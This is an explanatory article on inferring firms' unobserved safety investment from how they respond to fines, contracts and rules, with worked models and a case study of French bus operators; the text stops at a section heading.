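# Inferring firms' unobserved safety investment from their responses to regulation

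## Why regulators try to infer safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a firm commits, and the delay it accepts, to lower the risk of harm. Economists usually call it effort in their models. A regulator of bus companies, nuclear plants, banks or developers of artificial intelligence would like to know how much a firm invests in safety, but usually cannot observe it. Economists have therefore tried to infer it by watching how firms react when fines, contracts, inspections or reporting rules change, and working out what hidden choice would explain the reaction.

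Regulators learn little from more direct evidence of a firm's safety investment, such as accident records, internal accounts and published claims. Serious accidents are rare, so even ten years without one is weak evidence that a plant is careful. A plant with a 1 in 100 chance of an accident each year has about a 90% chance of a clean record over ten years, while a more careless plant with a 1 in 50 chance still has about an 82% chance. Firms' internal choices are private, and even full access to the accounts would not clearly show how much of an engineer's week went to safety and how much to reliability or sales. A careless firm can publish the same safety statement as easily as a careful one, so the statement does not help a regulator distinguish them unless someone can check it.

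A firm's spending on safety, the risk that results, and its compliance with a rule are different things, though discussions of the subject often conflate them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) separates them in a game-theoretic model of a company that provides a language model and several firms that build products on it. Investment is the number of data points that each company collects for safety training. The part of accident costs that training can remove is inversely proportional to that number raised to some power. If the power is one half, a firm must quadruple its data to halve that part of the costs. Data that a downstream firm collects for its own product also reduce risk more than the provider's general data, so two companies can spend the same and end with different risks. A firm that complies with a minimum safety level may be exactly at that level or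 far above it, and a firm that was already above it can comply without changing anything.

### Hidden actions and hidden types

A regulator can lack two kinds of information about a firm, and motor insurance illustrates both. Once a driver has bought a policy, the insurer cannot see how carefully she drives. Her care is a hidden action, and economists call the resulting incentive problem moral hazard. She may also have known before she bought the policy that her daily route runs along a dangerous road. That is a hidden type, a fixed fact about one party that the other does not know, and the resulting problem is adverse selection. For a firm, the hidden action is how much it invests in safety, and the most important hidden type is its cost of providing safety.

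Economists treat the regulator as a principal, who wants something done, and the firm as an agent, who does it and bears the cost. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström 1979) gave the hidden-action problem a form that economists still use. The agent chooses an action that is burdensome to him, and that action and chance together produce an outcome. The principal sees only the outcome, so she can base payment only on that, knowing that the agent will then do whatever suits him best. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. An early breakdown may mean poor work or bad luck. Tying the repairman's pay closely to when the machine breaks down would give him more reason to work hard, but he dislikes risk and would have to be compensated for bearing it. With Holmström's numbers, the resulting compromise has the repairman working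 half as hard as he would if the principal could watch him.

Holmström also proved that any additional signal about effort, however noisy, allows a better contract if it is free to obtain and adds to what can be learned from the outcome. For instance, a principal who can find out which component failed can be more lenient when the fault was outside the repairman's control. This gives a regulator a reason to look beyond accidents, though the proof does not show how much any particular signal is worth.

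Inference from responses depends on an idea in a footnote in the same paper. Within the model, the principal knows the payment rule and can work out what a rational agent will do under it, so she doesn't have to guess his effort from the outcome. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent can do nothing at no cost, work moderately at a cost of 1, or work hard at a cost of 2. Moderate work produces a middling or a good result with equal probability, and hard work produces a good result five times in six. A middling result is three times as probable under moderate work as under hard work, so seeing one suggests moderate work but doesn't prove it. Now suppose the principal pays 1 for a middling result and 3 for a good one. Moderate work earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after its cost, while hard work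 earns him 2⅔, or ⅔ after its cost. Anyone who knows the costs and the payments can tell that he will work moderately, without seeing any results.

A regulator rarely knows this much, because the firm's cost of safety is also hidden. The regulator therefore has to infer what costs would make the firm's observable choices sensible, and then infer the investment from those costs.

### What counts as a response

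A response is an observable change in what a firm does, chooses or pays when the rules it faces change, such as a fall in incidents after fines rise. A change in prices can also be a response. In Tsoy's model, the fee a provider can negotiate depends on how much its safety training saves its customers, even though the provider bears none of the accident costs directly. When a regulator offers a menu of contracts, the firm's choice among them is a response, and a well-designed menu can reveal the firm's type.

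Firms also sometimes pay for an exemption from a rule. A profit-maximising firm that pays $10 million for one shows that compliance would have cost it at least that much, and a firm that declines the same offer shows that compliance would cost it at most that much. Regulators need a further inference to get from the cost of complying to safety investment, and another to get to risk.

A firm can respond to regulation without changing how safe it is. Reported incidents can fall because the firm prevents them or because it stops reporting them. The second is gaming, which means improving what the regulator measures without improving safety. Gaming is a risk whenever an agent has several tasks and the principal rewards only some of them. Holmström's (2016) prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how his work moved from narrow models of pay for performance to models of employees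 with many tasks.

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023), a survey of methods for evaluating policy, distinguishes measuring the effect of an existing policy from predicting the effect of a new one. To measure an existing policy's effect, an analyst uses policy variation, meaning differences in rules across firms or over time. She can compare firms that face the rule with firms that do not, or the same firms before and after it, without having to explain why they reacted as they did. To predict the response to an untried policy, she needs some explanation of why firms react as they do, and she must assume that it will still hold under the new rule.

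Researchers can test such predictions. Todd and Wolpin describe how Daniel McFadden and colleagues forecast demand for San Francisco's BART rail system before it opened, then compared the forecast with actual use. But safety investment is harder to measure than ridership. Without an audit, a researcher can test a model of hidden investment only against the visible responses it predicts, and two models may predict the same responses while implying quite different levels of investment.

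### Identification and structural models

That last difficulty is a failure of identification. A hidden quantity is identified when only one value is compatible with the data and the assumptions. Heckman (2022) complains in *Econometric Causality* that analysts often confuse three tasks: defining the quantity of interest, establishing whether data could identify it, and estimating it. More data help with estimation, but they don't help if the available kind of data cannot identify the quantity.

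The standard economic model of regulation, which Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published in 1986, shows why. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the scientific background to Tirole's Nobel prize, sets out a simplified version. The firm's production cost equals its type (what production would cost with no effort to save money) minus its effort. The regulator sees the cost but not the type or the effort. A cost of 90 fits a type of 100 and an effort of 10 as well as it fits a type of 95 and an effort of 5, and the regulator could not tell which was right even from a century of accounts showing 90 every year.

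A change in policy can reveal a firm's hidden effort to cut costs. Suppose the regulator used to reimburse whatever the firm spent, and the cost was 100. The regulator switches to a fixed payment, so the firm keeps every dollar it saves, and the cost falls to 90. If the firm made no effort under reimbursement and its type has not changed, its effort now saves 10. If managers may have made some effort all along out of professional pride, 10 is only a lower bound. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that data and assumptions confine the hidden quantity to a range. That range may be all the regulator needs if it lies entirely above or below the level that concerns it.

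The regulator's problem in the Laffont–Tirole model is easier than most safety problems because effort there lowers a cost that appears in the accounts every year. Safety investment lowers the probability of an accident, which accounts don't record.

Inferring safety investment from firms' responses in a real industry requires a structural model. Attanasio (2018), in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, describes the approach as using behavioural models to provide a framework for an agent's decision problem. The analyst specifies what the firm wants, knows and can do, leaving quantities such as the cost of safety unknown. She works out what the firm would choose for each set of possible values, then keeps the values whose predicted choices best match the observed ones. The uses of such a model include measuring a hidden quantity and assessing a policy that nobody has yet adopted (Bertomeu,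 Liang and Marinovic, *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research*).

Critics object that the answers depend too much on the assumptions, and researchers who use the method concede much of this. Todd and Wolpin note that structural models almost always need extra assumptions about the shape of equations and the distribution of errors, which researchers choose partly to make the computation easier. Bertomeu and colleagues warn that a test of a model's fit tests both its economics and these technical choices together. A poor fit therefore does not show which of them is at fault. A good fit does not show that the model is right either, because two different models can make the same predictions.

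### Why past correlations are not enough

The classic argument against simply extrapolating from past data on rules and outcomes comes from macroeconomics. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, pointed out that the equations in the forecasting models of his day summarised decisions people had made under the policies of the time. People choose what is best for them given the policy they expect, so a change in policy changes their decisions and therefore the equations.

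His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In Lucas's version, suppliers see the price of their own goods and have to guess how much of any rise is general inflation. They produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected:

output − trend = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

While average inflation stays the same, expected inflation is constant, and each extra point of inflation in the data goes with k more output. If a government tries to exploit this relation by permanently raising inflation by one point, expected inflation also rises by one point, and output is no higher once suppliers have adjusted. The correlation, though real, is therefore useless for choosing this policy. Lucas granted that the models forecast well in the short run, but denied that this was evidence they would be accurate about policies not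 yet in place.

The same thing can happen with safety. Suppose careful chemical plants record more of their near misses, and over the years a regulator finds fewer accidents at plants with long records. If the regulator starts rewarding long records, careless plants will lengthen theirs too, and record length will no longer distinguish the careful plants. To foresee this, the regulator needs a model of what plant operators want, which a correlation between records and accidents doesn't provide.

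Lucas's remedy was to model how behaviour depends on the policy rule, which he thought workable only for rules that the people affected know and understand. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon which found that this remedy is vulnerable to the logic of Lucas's own critique, and proposes that economists model the choice of policy as well. The point also applies to safety regulation, because regulators tend to tighten rules after accidents. Firms can anticipate this, so some of what looks like a response to a new rule may have begun before the rule existed.

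### What every inference must assume

Inferring a firm's safety investment from its responses to regulation requires assumptions about the firm's objective, what it knows, how investment lowers risk, and what caused the regulation to vary.

Most models, including Tsoy's, assume that firms maximize profit. If managers also care about their reputation among engineers, or about being first to market, the same response to regulation implies a different cost of safety. Even if a firm cares only about profit, limited liability means it cannot pay more than its assets, so raising a fine beyond that amount does not deter it further. An analyst who overlooks this may take a firm's indifference to a higher fine as a sign that safety is very expensive for it.

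The firm's information matters because a firm responds to the rule it believes it faces. If it expects a new fine to be repealed within a year, it will invest less than if it expects the fine to last. Lucas held that outsiders can predict responses only when they and the people they study share expectations about the future. The firm may also misjudge how much a precaution helps, in which case its choices reveal mistaken beliefs about safety.

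Without a link from investment to risk, an analyst may work out what a firm spends on safety and still not know how dangerous the firm is. That link usually comes from outside the data on firms' responses to regulation. Tsoy takes it from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors fall as its training data grow. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. The exact form of the link matters a lot, because if the power in Tsoy's cost formula is one quarter instead of one half, halving the removable accident cost takes sixteen times the data instead of four times.

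To use policy variation, the analyst has to know why some firms faced a stricter rule than others. If inspectors go mainly to plants they already distrust, inspected plants may have more accidents than the rest even though inspection makes them safer. Choosing plants by lottery would remove this problem, but regulators seldom do it. In 1986, Robert LaLonde compared several statistical substitutes for random assignment with a randomised trial of a job-training programme. As Todd and Wolpin recount, the methods gave conflicting estimates that were far from the experimental result, although later researchers attributed this partly to his limited data.

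## What a firm's choices can reveal in principle

Suppose a firm cares only about its expected costs, understands the rules, and faces a fine that changes for reasons unrelated to its own record. A small numerical model then shows which hidden quantities a regulator can recover from the firm's responses, and which it can't.

The firm runs a plant that may have a serious accident in any given year. If it spends nothing on safety, the probability of an accident is p₀. If it spends s, in millions of dollars a year, the probability falls to

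p = p₀ × exp(−s/A)

Under this formula, each extra million cuts the risk by the same proportion. The number A measures how expensive safety is. When A is 3, it takes about $2.1 million to halve the risk. An accident costs the firm a fine F and a private loss R, such as wrecked equipment and lost customers, both in millions. The firm chooses s to minimise its total expected cost:

s + (F + R) × p

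One more dollar of safety spending lowers the expected cost of accidents by (F + R) × p/A dollars. The firm keeps spending while that saving exceeds a dollar and stops when the two are equal, so its risk ends up at

p = A / (F + R)

If A is 3 and R is 50, the firm chooses a risk of 3/100, or 3%, when the fine is $50 million, and 3/150, or 2%, when the fine is $100 million.

The regulator knows the formula, both fines and both risks, but not A, R or s. The first response gives A = 0.03 × (50 + R), and the second gives A = 0.02 × (100 + R). Only R = 50 and A = 3 satisfy both equations, so the two responses identify both numbers. The regulator can then calculate the firm's extra safety spending without seeing its accounts, because moving from a 3% risk to a 2% risk costs 3 × ln(1.5), or about $1.2 million a year.

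### How much the formula contributes

Much of this precision comes from the assumed link between spending and risk. If risk is instead inversely proportional to the square of spending, the same two responses imply a private loss of about $9.7 million and extra spending of about $0.8 million. A third fine could help the regulator choose between the formulas, but not easily, because their predictions are close. At a fine of $150 million, the predicted risk is 1.50% under the first formula and 1.56% under the second.

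A regulator can also estimate a range for the firm's safety costs without using the formula. In *Robust Contracts*, Antic and Georgiadis (2022) study a principal who has seen an agent's responses to a few contracts and assumes little more than that the agent chose the best available response each time. Their reasoning also applies to the example. At the lower fine, an accident costs the firm $100 million in total, so cutting its risk from 3% to 2% would have saved $1 million in expected accident costs. The firm didn't make that cut, so it must cost at least $1 million. At the higher fine, the same cut saves $1.5 million, and the firm made it, so it must cost at most $1.5 million. The true cost, $1.2 million, is within this range.

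This calculation assumes that the private loss of $50 million is known. If the regulator knows only that R is not negative, it can conclude that the firm spent at least $0.5 million more, but it cannot put an upper limit on the extra spending.

### What the responses leave hidden

Even with the right formula, the regulator can't work out a firm's total safety spending. Two firms could have the same A and R but different risks before any safety spending (p₀), 10% for one and 40% for the other. Reducing the risk to 2% would cost the first firm about $4.8 million a year and the second about $9.0 million. But p₀ doesn't appear in the equation for the chosen risk, so the firms respond identically to every fine high enough to make both spend on safety, and observing more such fines would not help.

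Mistaken beliefs cause a different problem. Suppose the firm believes that its risk is b times the true value. It then acts as if accidents were that much rarer or more common, and its true risk becomes

p = (A/b) / (F + R)

The responses now reveal only A/b. A value of 3 could come from a firm with correct beliefs and A = 3, or from a firm with A = 1.5 that believes its risk is half its true level. For the second firm, moving from 3% to 2% cost 1.5 × ln(1.5), or about $0.6 million. An analyst who assumes that firms judge risk correctly would mistake this firm's error for a high cost of safety and estimate its extra spending at twice the true amount.

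The two explanations call for different policies. If the regulator convinced the second firm of its true risk, the firm would cut that risk from 2% to 1% with no change in the fine. The same information would not change the first firm's behavior, because that firm already knows its true risk. When firms lack a long accident record from which to learn their true risk, as AI developers do, b may be far above or below 1.

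The table compares three firms that respond identically to the two fines but would pay different sums if someone offered them the chance. The last two rows give these sums.

| | Baseline firm | Firm with a more hazardous plant | Optimistic firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of safety, A | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Risk with no safety spending, p₀ | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Believed risk divided by true risk, b | 1 | 1 | ½ |
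| Risk at fines of $50m and $100m | 3% and 2% | 3% and 2% | 3% and 2% |
| Extra safety spending at the higher fine | $1.2m | $1.2m | $0.6m |
| Total safety spending at the higher fine | $4.8m | $9.0m | $2.4m |
| Most it would pay to cut the fine from $100m to $99m | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Most it would pay to be rid of all accident costs | $7.8m | $12.0m | $3.9m |

### What a firm would pay for a lower fine

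Consider a cut in the fine from $100 million to $99 million. If the baseline firm changes nothing, it has a 2% chance of saving $1 million, which is worth $20,000. It could also trim its safety spending a little, but that gains it almost nothing. At the level it has chosen, the last dollar spent on safety saves just a dollar of expected accident costs, so a small trim saves about as much as it loses. The exact value of the cut, trimming included, is $20,067. For a small change in the fine, therefore:

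most the firm would pay = believed risk × reduction in the fine

Economists call this an envelope result, and it doesn't require safety spending to be a single number. In *The converse envelope theorem*, Sinander (2019) proves a version that places no structure on the set of choices, so a firm could be choosing among any combinations of staff, equipment and delay. He also proves the converse, that whenever the envelope formula holds, so does a first-order condition for the best choice.

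A regulator could use the result to tell the optimistic firm from the baseline firm by offering each a $1 million reduction in any future fine in return for $15,000 a year. The baseline firm would accept and the optimistic firm would decline. By varying the price, the regulator could find that the optimistic firm will pay at most $10,000 a year, which implies that it believes its risk is 1%. If the regulator knows that the true risk is 2%, it can conclude that b is one half. The responses to the two fines gave A/b = 3, so A must be 1.5.

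A firm would also offer only $10,000 if it judged its accident risk correctly but expected to escape half of its fines. With A = 1.5 and a private loss of $25 million, that firm would choose risks of 3% and 2% too. The regulator would still get A and the extra spending right, but it might send the firm accident statistics when it needed to show that it collects fines. Attitudes to risk also complicate the inference, because a firm that dislikes gambles will pay more than the expected saving, as people do for insurance.

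The envelope result holds because a firm's costs barely change when it moves slightly away from its best choice, but this also makes inference fragile. If the baseline firm ignored the rise in the fine and stayed at a 3% risk, it would lose only about $0.28 million a year, or less than 4% of its total expected cost. A slightly inattentive firm might therefore not respond at all, and an analyst who assumed perfect optimisation would badly misjudge its costs. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies this problem from the side of a principal who plans for the worst action, from her point of view, among all those within a given margin of the agent's best. With a margin of $0.28 million, the firm in the example could choose any risk from about 1.25% to 3% under the higher fine.

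### What choices between contracts identify

In *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, Sinander (2024) asks what an observer who never sees an agent's effort could learn from his choices between contracts. In the model, a contract specifies the agent's pay for each possible outcome. The agent knows how burdensome each level of effort would be for him and has beliefs about how likely it makes each outcome. The observer knows only which contract he prefers from any pair.

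By Sinander's identification theorem, these choices determine the agent's attitude to risk and the least cost at which he believes he could bring about each probability distribution over outcomes. For a firm that either has an accident or doesn't, these costs are the amounts the firm thinks it would have to spend to bring its accident risk down to 5%, 2% or any other level.

The argument also shows how to work out the cost of achieving each distribution of outcomes. The agent's choices between payments that don't depend on the outcome, including gambles with known odds, reveal his attitude to risk. The observer then finds, for every contract, the fixed payment the agent likes equally well, which measures what the contract is worth to him when he chooses his best effort. The contract must be worth at least as much to him as what he would get by aiming for any particular distribution, minus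 the cost of achieving it. Each contract therefore sets a lower limit on that cost, and the highest of these limits equals the cost.

In the example, the fixed payment corresponds to the most a firm would pay to avoid all accident costs. At a fine of $50 million, the baseline firm would pay $6.6 million. Its expected accident costs at a 2% risk would be $2 million, so reaching 2% must cost at least $4.6 million. Otherwise the firm would reduce its risk to 2% rather than pay $6.6 million. The same calculation gives a lower limit of $4.8 million at a fine of $100 million and $4.4 million at a fine of $200 million. The highest limit over all fines is $4.8 million, which equals what the firm spends to reach 2%.

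This reveals the total spending that responses to fines did not, but only because the firm considered being freed from every accident cost. Abolishing only the $100 million fine and leaving the firm's private loss in place would not be enough, because the baseline firm and the firm with the more hazardous plant would pay the same maximum, $3.3 million, for that.

No regulator will have all the data that the theorem requires. The observer needs the agent's choice from every pair of contracts, including those with fixed pay. To offer the equivalent of fixed pay, a regulator would have to waive the firm's fines and compensate it for lost customers, and a firm that accepted would have no reason to spend on safety. The theorem also requires that the possible rewards or losses, measured by how much the agent cares about them, be unlimited in at least one direction. To learn from fines what a 0.1%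 risk would cost the baseline firm, the regulator would need to observe its choices at a fine of almost $3 billion, and many firms could not be made to pay that much because of limited liability.

The model is at least testable, because Sinander lists six conditions that together capture everything it implies about choices. One is that flat payments must not affect effort, so a firm that cuts maintenance because a flat levy has left it short of cash doesn't fit the model. Another is that an agent who likes two contracts equally must not prefer a coin toss between them to either one, since he would have to choose his effort before knowing which contract applied.

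Even with perfect data, the observer doesn't recover effort itself. In Sinander's model, effort is only a label for a cost and the distribution of outcomes that the agent expects. A firm that employs 100 safety engineers at $50,000 each and one that employs 50 at $100,000 each would make the same choices if they expected the same risk. The regulator would learn that each was spending $5 million, but not how many engineers it had.

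The price list also reflects the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong in two ways. An overconfident agent overestimates how much he can influence the outcome, and an optimistic one expects better outcomes than he should. Sinander gives an example in which raising the chance of a good outcome to p costs α × (p − β)², where β is the chance the agent gets for free and α determines how quickly the cost rises as p moves away from β. A more confident agent has a lower α, and a more optimistic one has a higher β.

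Greater confidence and greater optimism both make a bonus for success more attractive relative to fixed pay. The two agents would differ over a bonus for failure, which the confident agent thinks he could earn by working towards failure and the optimist expects to miss. Sinander shows that contracts that pay more for better outcomes cannot, on their own, distinguish confidence from optimism. Fines for accidents are all contracts of this type, and no regulator will pay a firm for having an accident. A regulator would therefore have to compare the firm's beliefs with outside evidence on the true risk to tell confidence from optimism, as in the test with the $15,000 offer.

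### Improving a rule without recovering effort

A regulator that only wants to improve its rule may not need to know what the firm spends. In the example, once the regulator has found that A/b is 3 and R is 50, it can predict that a fine of $150 million will reduce the risk to 1.5%. The prediction is correct for all three firms in the table, although their total spending and beliefs differ.

Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, develop this idea for employers. They begin with a manager who pays teenagers a fixed amount for every set of kitchen knives they sell. Say the profit on a set is $20 before pay, the seller gets $5 of it, and average sales are 100 sets. An extra dollar per set adds $100 to the wage bill on existing sales, so it pays off if it brings in more than about seven extra sales. The manager can find out whether it does without knowing how tiring the work is. She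 runs an A/B test, offering the higher rate to a randomly chosen group and comparing its sales with everyone else's.

Most contracts have more features than a single rate, but Georgiadis and Powell show that one test can be enough to predict the effect of any small change, provided that the employer knows how workers value money. A worker raises his effort until the disutility of a little more equals the utility he expects from the extra pay, which Georgiadis and Powell call his marginal incentive. By comparing the two groups' results, the employer learns which levels of output become more likely as effort rises. She can then calculate how much the test changed the marginal incentive and how strongly workers responded. She can also calculate how any other small change in the contract would alter the marginal incentive, and so predict its effect on effort.

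For large changes, two further conditions are sufficient. The first is that each extra unit of effort shifts the probabilities of the different output levels by the same amount. The second is that effort responds to the marginal incentive I with a constant elasticity ε:

ln(effort) = β + ε × ln(I)

Here β is a constant in the workers' cost function, unrelated to the β in Sinander's example. Two contracts give two points on this line, which determine β and ε.

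Georgiadis and Powell tried the method on an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, in which online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each worker got a dollar plus, in most groups, a rate per point or a bonus for reaching 2,000 points. Average scores ranged from 1,521 with no incentive to 2,188 with an 80-cent bonus. Georgiadis and Powell used each pair of contracts of the same kind, either two rates or two bonuses, to predict the average score under the other incentive contracts. The predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual scores and were off by 1.59% on average, while the scores under different contracts differed by 6.4% on average.

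They also estimated that an employer with one such test could achieve about 68% of the profit gain available to an employer who knew everything about the workers. They did not try out the improved contracts, but calculated both gains from a fuller model fitted to all seven groups. In a second experiment, with a data-entry task, the same exercise gave an average prediction error of 5.14% and an estimated 75% or so of the possible gain.

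Pairs that combined a rate with a bonus did worse, with a worst-case error of 10.7%. Workers on a bonus could watch their score and often stopped just past 2,000, whereas the model assumes they choose their effort once at the start. A regulator that tests a fine against a pass-or-fail standard could run into the same problem if firms aim to barely pass.

The workers with no incentive scored 1,521 points, perhaps out of interest or pride, although the basic model predicts that they would do nothing. An employer needs a third contract to measure such outside motives. In the safety model, R is also a motive that operates without a fine. Two fines were enough to find R only because the formula had already fixed how strongly risk responds to the total loss.

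Firms work on several things, such as maintenance, training and output. When there are several kinds of effort, the employer needs additional test contracts and must know in advance how each kind affects what she measures. The method also assumes very large samples and workers who respond only to their current contract. Workers who suspect that good results will lead to tougher terms later may hold back during the test.

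Without conditions on how agents respond, an employer can guarantee herself much less. In Antic and Georgiadis's model, she wants the highest profit she can be sure of. If she has seen only one contract in use, she can do no better than keep it, because lower pay might make the agent's current work no longer worth his while, and higher pay might buy the same work for more money. If she has seen two or more, she can sometimes find a new contract that guarantees a higher profit. But when Antic and Georgiadis checked all 127 combinations of the key-pressing contracts, the most profitable contract already in use always gave the best guarantee. *Data Driven Contract Design* (Burkett and Rosenthal, 2024) similarly finds that the best contract is either one already observed or a mixture of observed contracts with a share of the employer's profit added. A regulator that insisted on such guarantees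 would therefore have little reason to expect a handful of past rules to point to a safer new one.

### Changes in rules as statistical instruments

Regulators sometimes have a noisy measure of safety work, such as an inspector's score for maintenance. Errors in the scores bias estimates of how much harm better maintenance avoids. If the errors vary as much as true maintenance quality, half of the variation in scores is noise, and a standard regression of avoided harm on scores will make each point of quality look half as valuable as it is.

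A rule change can correct this if it serves as an instrument, meaning that it shifts the hidden quantity, is unrelated to the errors in measuring that quantity, and affects the outcome only through that quantity. Suppose a regulator raises the fine for a random half of plants. Their average maintenance score rises from 4 to 6, and they avoid $1 million more harm per plant than the others. Inspectors' errors average out within each group, so the regulator can attribute $500,000 of avoided harm to each point of quality.

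Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, applies this to an agent with several tasks. The principal sees a noisy signal of the effort put into each task and the total benefit, and wants to know how much each task contributes. Zuo shows that when the contract varies, the true contributions satisfy

average of [contract × (benefit − contributions × signals)] = 0

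Here "contract" means the list of rates paid for each signal. This gives one equation for each task, and the principal solves the equations for the contributions. The rates must vary in at least as many independent ways as there are tasks. If a regulator always raises the penalties for poor training and poor maintenance together, it can't separate their contributions. With enough variation, the principal needs about four times as many observations to halve the error.

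Finding what each task contributes doesn't require a model of the agent's costs, but choosing the best contract does. For that, Zuo assumes that the principal knows how costs grow with the scale of effort. If doubling all effort quadruples its cost, the best contract pays the agent half of what each task contributes.

Zuo suggests that in policymaking the policy itself may serve as the instrument. This depends on two assumptions of the model that regulation can easily break. First, the signals must be right on average under every contract, but a higher fine may lead plants to tidy up for inspectors. If one of the two points gained in the example is only tidying, the real improvement is one point, worth $1 million, twice the estimate. Second, the fine must affect harm only through the work being measured. If plants respond partly by running fewer hours, some of the avoided harm does not come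 from maintenance, and the estimate will be too high.

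## French bus operators: estimating effort from contracts

In the 1980s some French cities refunded whatever their bus operators spent, while others paid a sum agreed in advance. Philippe Gagnepain and Marc Ivaldi used this difference to estimate how hard each operator's managers worked to keep costs down. They built on the model in Laffont and Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986), in which a firm's cost equals its type minus its effort.

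### Fixed prices, cost-plus and menus

Suppose a bus operator's type, θ, is 100 million francs a year, and effort e by its managers lowers its cost to θ − e. Effort burdens the managers, and the burden grows faster than the saving. If the burden is equivalent to losing e²/20, with e in millions of francs, then saving 10 million feels like losing 5 million, and saving 20 million feels like losing 20 million.

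Under a fixed-price contract, the city pays a set sum P and the operator bears its own costs. The operator's gain is P − (θ − e) − e²/20, which is highest when e is 10. Beyond that point, the burden of extra effort outweighs the savings. Under a cost-plus contract, the city refunds all costs and adds a fee. The operator's gain is then the fee minus e²/20, which is highest when e is zero. The operator's type does not affect either result, so efficient and inefficient operators both make an effort of 10 under the fixed-price contract and none under the cost-plus contract.

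A fixed price therefore gives the better incentive, but the city doesn't know what price to set. Suppose one operator in five is efficient, with a type of 80, and the rest have a type of 100. Running the network costs an efficient operator 75 and an inefficient one 95, including the burden of effort. The city needs buses and can't tell the two types apart, so it has to offer 95, which leaves an efficient operator with a profit of 20. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the operator earns it only by knowing its own type when the city doesn't.

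The city can reduce the rent by offering a choice of two contracts. The first pays a fixed price of 85. The second pays 48.75 and refunds half of whatever the operator spends. An operator that bears half its costs makes an effort of 5. Under the second contract, an inefficient operator therefore spends 95 and receives 96.25, just enough to compensate it for its effort. It would lose 10 under the fixed price. An efficient operator would gain 10 under either contract, so a fixed price slightly above 85 would attract it. The city now pays about 94 on average instead of 95, and the operator's choice reveals its type. The saving comes from weakening the inefficient operator's incentive, which makes its contract less attractive to an efficient operator and halves the rent.

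With many types of firm, the best menu has many contracts. The most efficient firm picks the fixed price and the least efficient picks the contract closest to cost-plus, each "purely out of self-interest", in the words of the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*. Some proposals for regulating AI developers use menus of this kind.

A general result called the revelation principle means that the regulator need not search for a cleverer scheme than this. Suppose some elaborate system of bonuses and negotiations leads each type of operator to a particular cost and payment. The regulator could instead ask the operator for its type and promise it the cost and payment that an operator of that type would have reached under the old system. Lying would get the operator only what it could have had by imitating another type under the old system, which it had already chosen not to do, so it has no reason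 to lie. The regulator can therefore achieve the results of any scheme with one in which firms report their types truthfully, and a firm can report its type by choosing from a menu. However, the regulator has to keep her promise, because, as Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) explains, a firm that expects her to tighten its terms later may hold back from cutting costs.

A regulator might also pay to learn more about the firm's type. Better information is more valuable when taxes do more damage to the economy, because the information rents they fund then do more harm. But Zimper and Molefinyane (2021) point out in *When is Knowledge Acquisition Socially Beneficial in the Laffont–Tirole Regulatory Framework?* that an expert hired with tax money also costs society more in that case.

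### Contracts in 59 French cities

*Incentive regulatory policies* (Gagnepain and Ivaldi, 2002) uses data from an annual survey of French urban transport. The data contain 531 annual observations of 59 networks from 1985 to 1993. All the networks served areas with more than 100,000 inhabitants, but the survey did not cover Paris, Lyon or Marseille. A single operator ran each network, and the local authority owned the buses and infrastructure.

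Under the cost-plus contracts, the authority kept the fares, reimbursed the operator's costs and paid it a fee. Under the fixed-price contracts, the operator kept the fares and received a subsidy equal to the deficit both sides expected. If costs were higher than expected, the operator bore the loss.

The authorities did not offer operators a menu of contracts. According to Gagnepain and Ivaldi, the contract in each city depended more on the city's history than on its operator. Almost all contracts were cost-plus in the 1970s, when local governments were strongly committed to financing public transport, and many authorities switched to fixed-price contracts as costs rose. During the years of the study, contracts renewed automatically and only 1.1% of arrangements changed from one form to the other. The estimates therefore rely almost entirely on comparing different cities, rather than the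 same operator before and after a change.

### Separating effort from type

Labour makes up more than half of operating costs, and Gagnepain and Ivaldi assume that operators know much more than authorities about how productively drivers work. In their model,

labour employed = labour needed × exp(θ − e)

Here θ measures conditions that push up staffing, such as traffic congestion and conflicts with unions, and e measures what managers do to counteract them, such as training and monitoring drivers. Both are between 0 and 1. The model also includes capacity, wages, other input prices and the number of vehicles. With these held constant, Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimate that

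ln(cost) = constant + 0.45 × (θ − e) + error

If θ exceeds e by 0.1, for example, the network costs about 4.6% more than it needs to.

This equation alone cannot separate θ from e. A standard model of inefficiency doesn't try to, and combines managerial effort and productive ability in one term, as Gagnepain and Ivaldi note in a companion paper, *Stochastic Frontiers and Asymmetric Information Models*. The contracts supply the missing information. A cost-plus operator's e is zero, so its unexplained cost reflects only θ and error. A fixed-price operator raises its effort until a little more would be as much of a burden as the money it saved. Gagnepain and Ivaldi assume that the burden is exp(αe) − 1, where α determines how steeply it rises. The operator's effort then satisfies

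α × exp(αe) = 0.45 × cost

If the two groups of operators have the same distribution of types, any remaining difference in cost between them must come from effort, and that difference determines α. The analyst can then estimate each operator's θ from its unexplained cost and use the formula to calculate its effort.

The assumption of equal distributions is crucial. Gagnepain and Ivaldi tested it by letting the distributions differ and reported no significant improvement in fit, but the improvement appears significant based on their published figures. The average log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rises from 0.594 to 0.601. Over 531 observations, the conventional test statistic is about 7.4, above the usual 5% threshold of 6.0. In this version, the estimated average θ is about 0.30 under fixed-price contracts and 0.21 under cost-plus. If the difference is real, fixed-price operators faced harder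 conditions, and the main model probably understates how much their managers saved.

### What the operators' costs revealed

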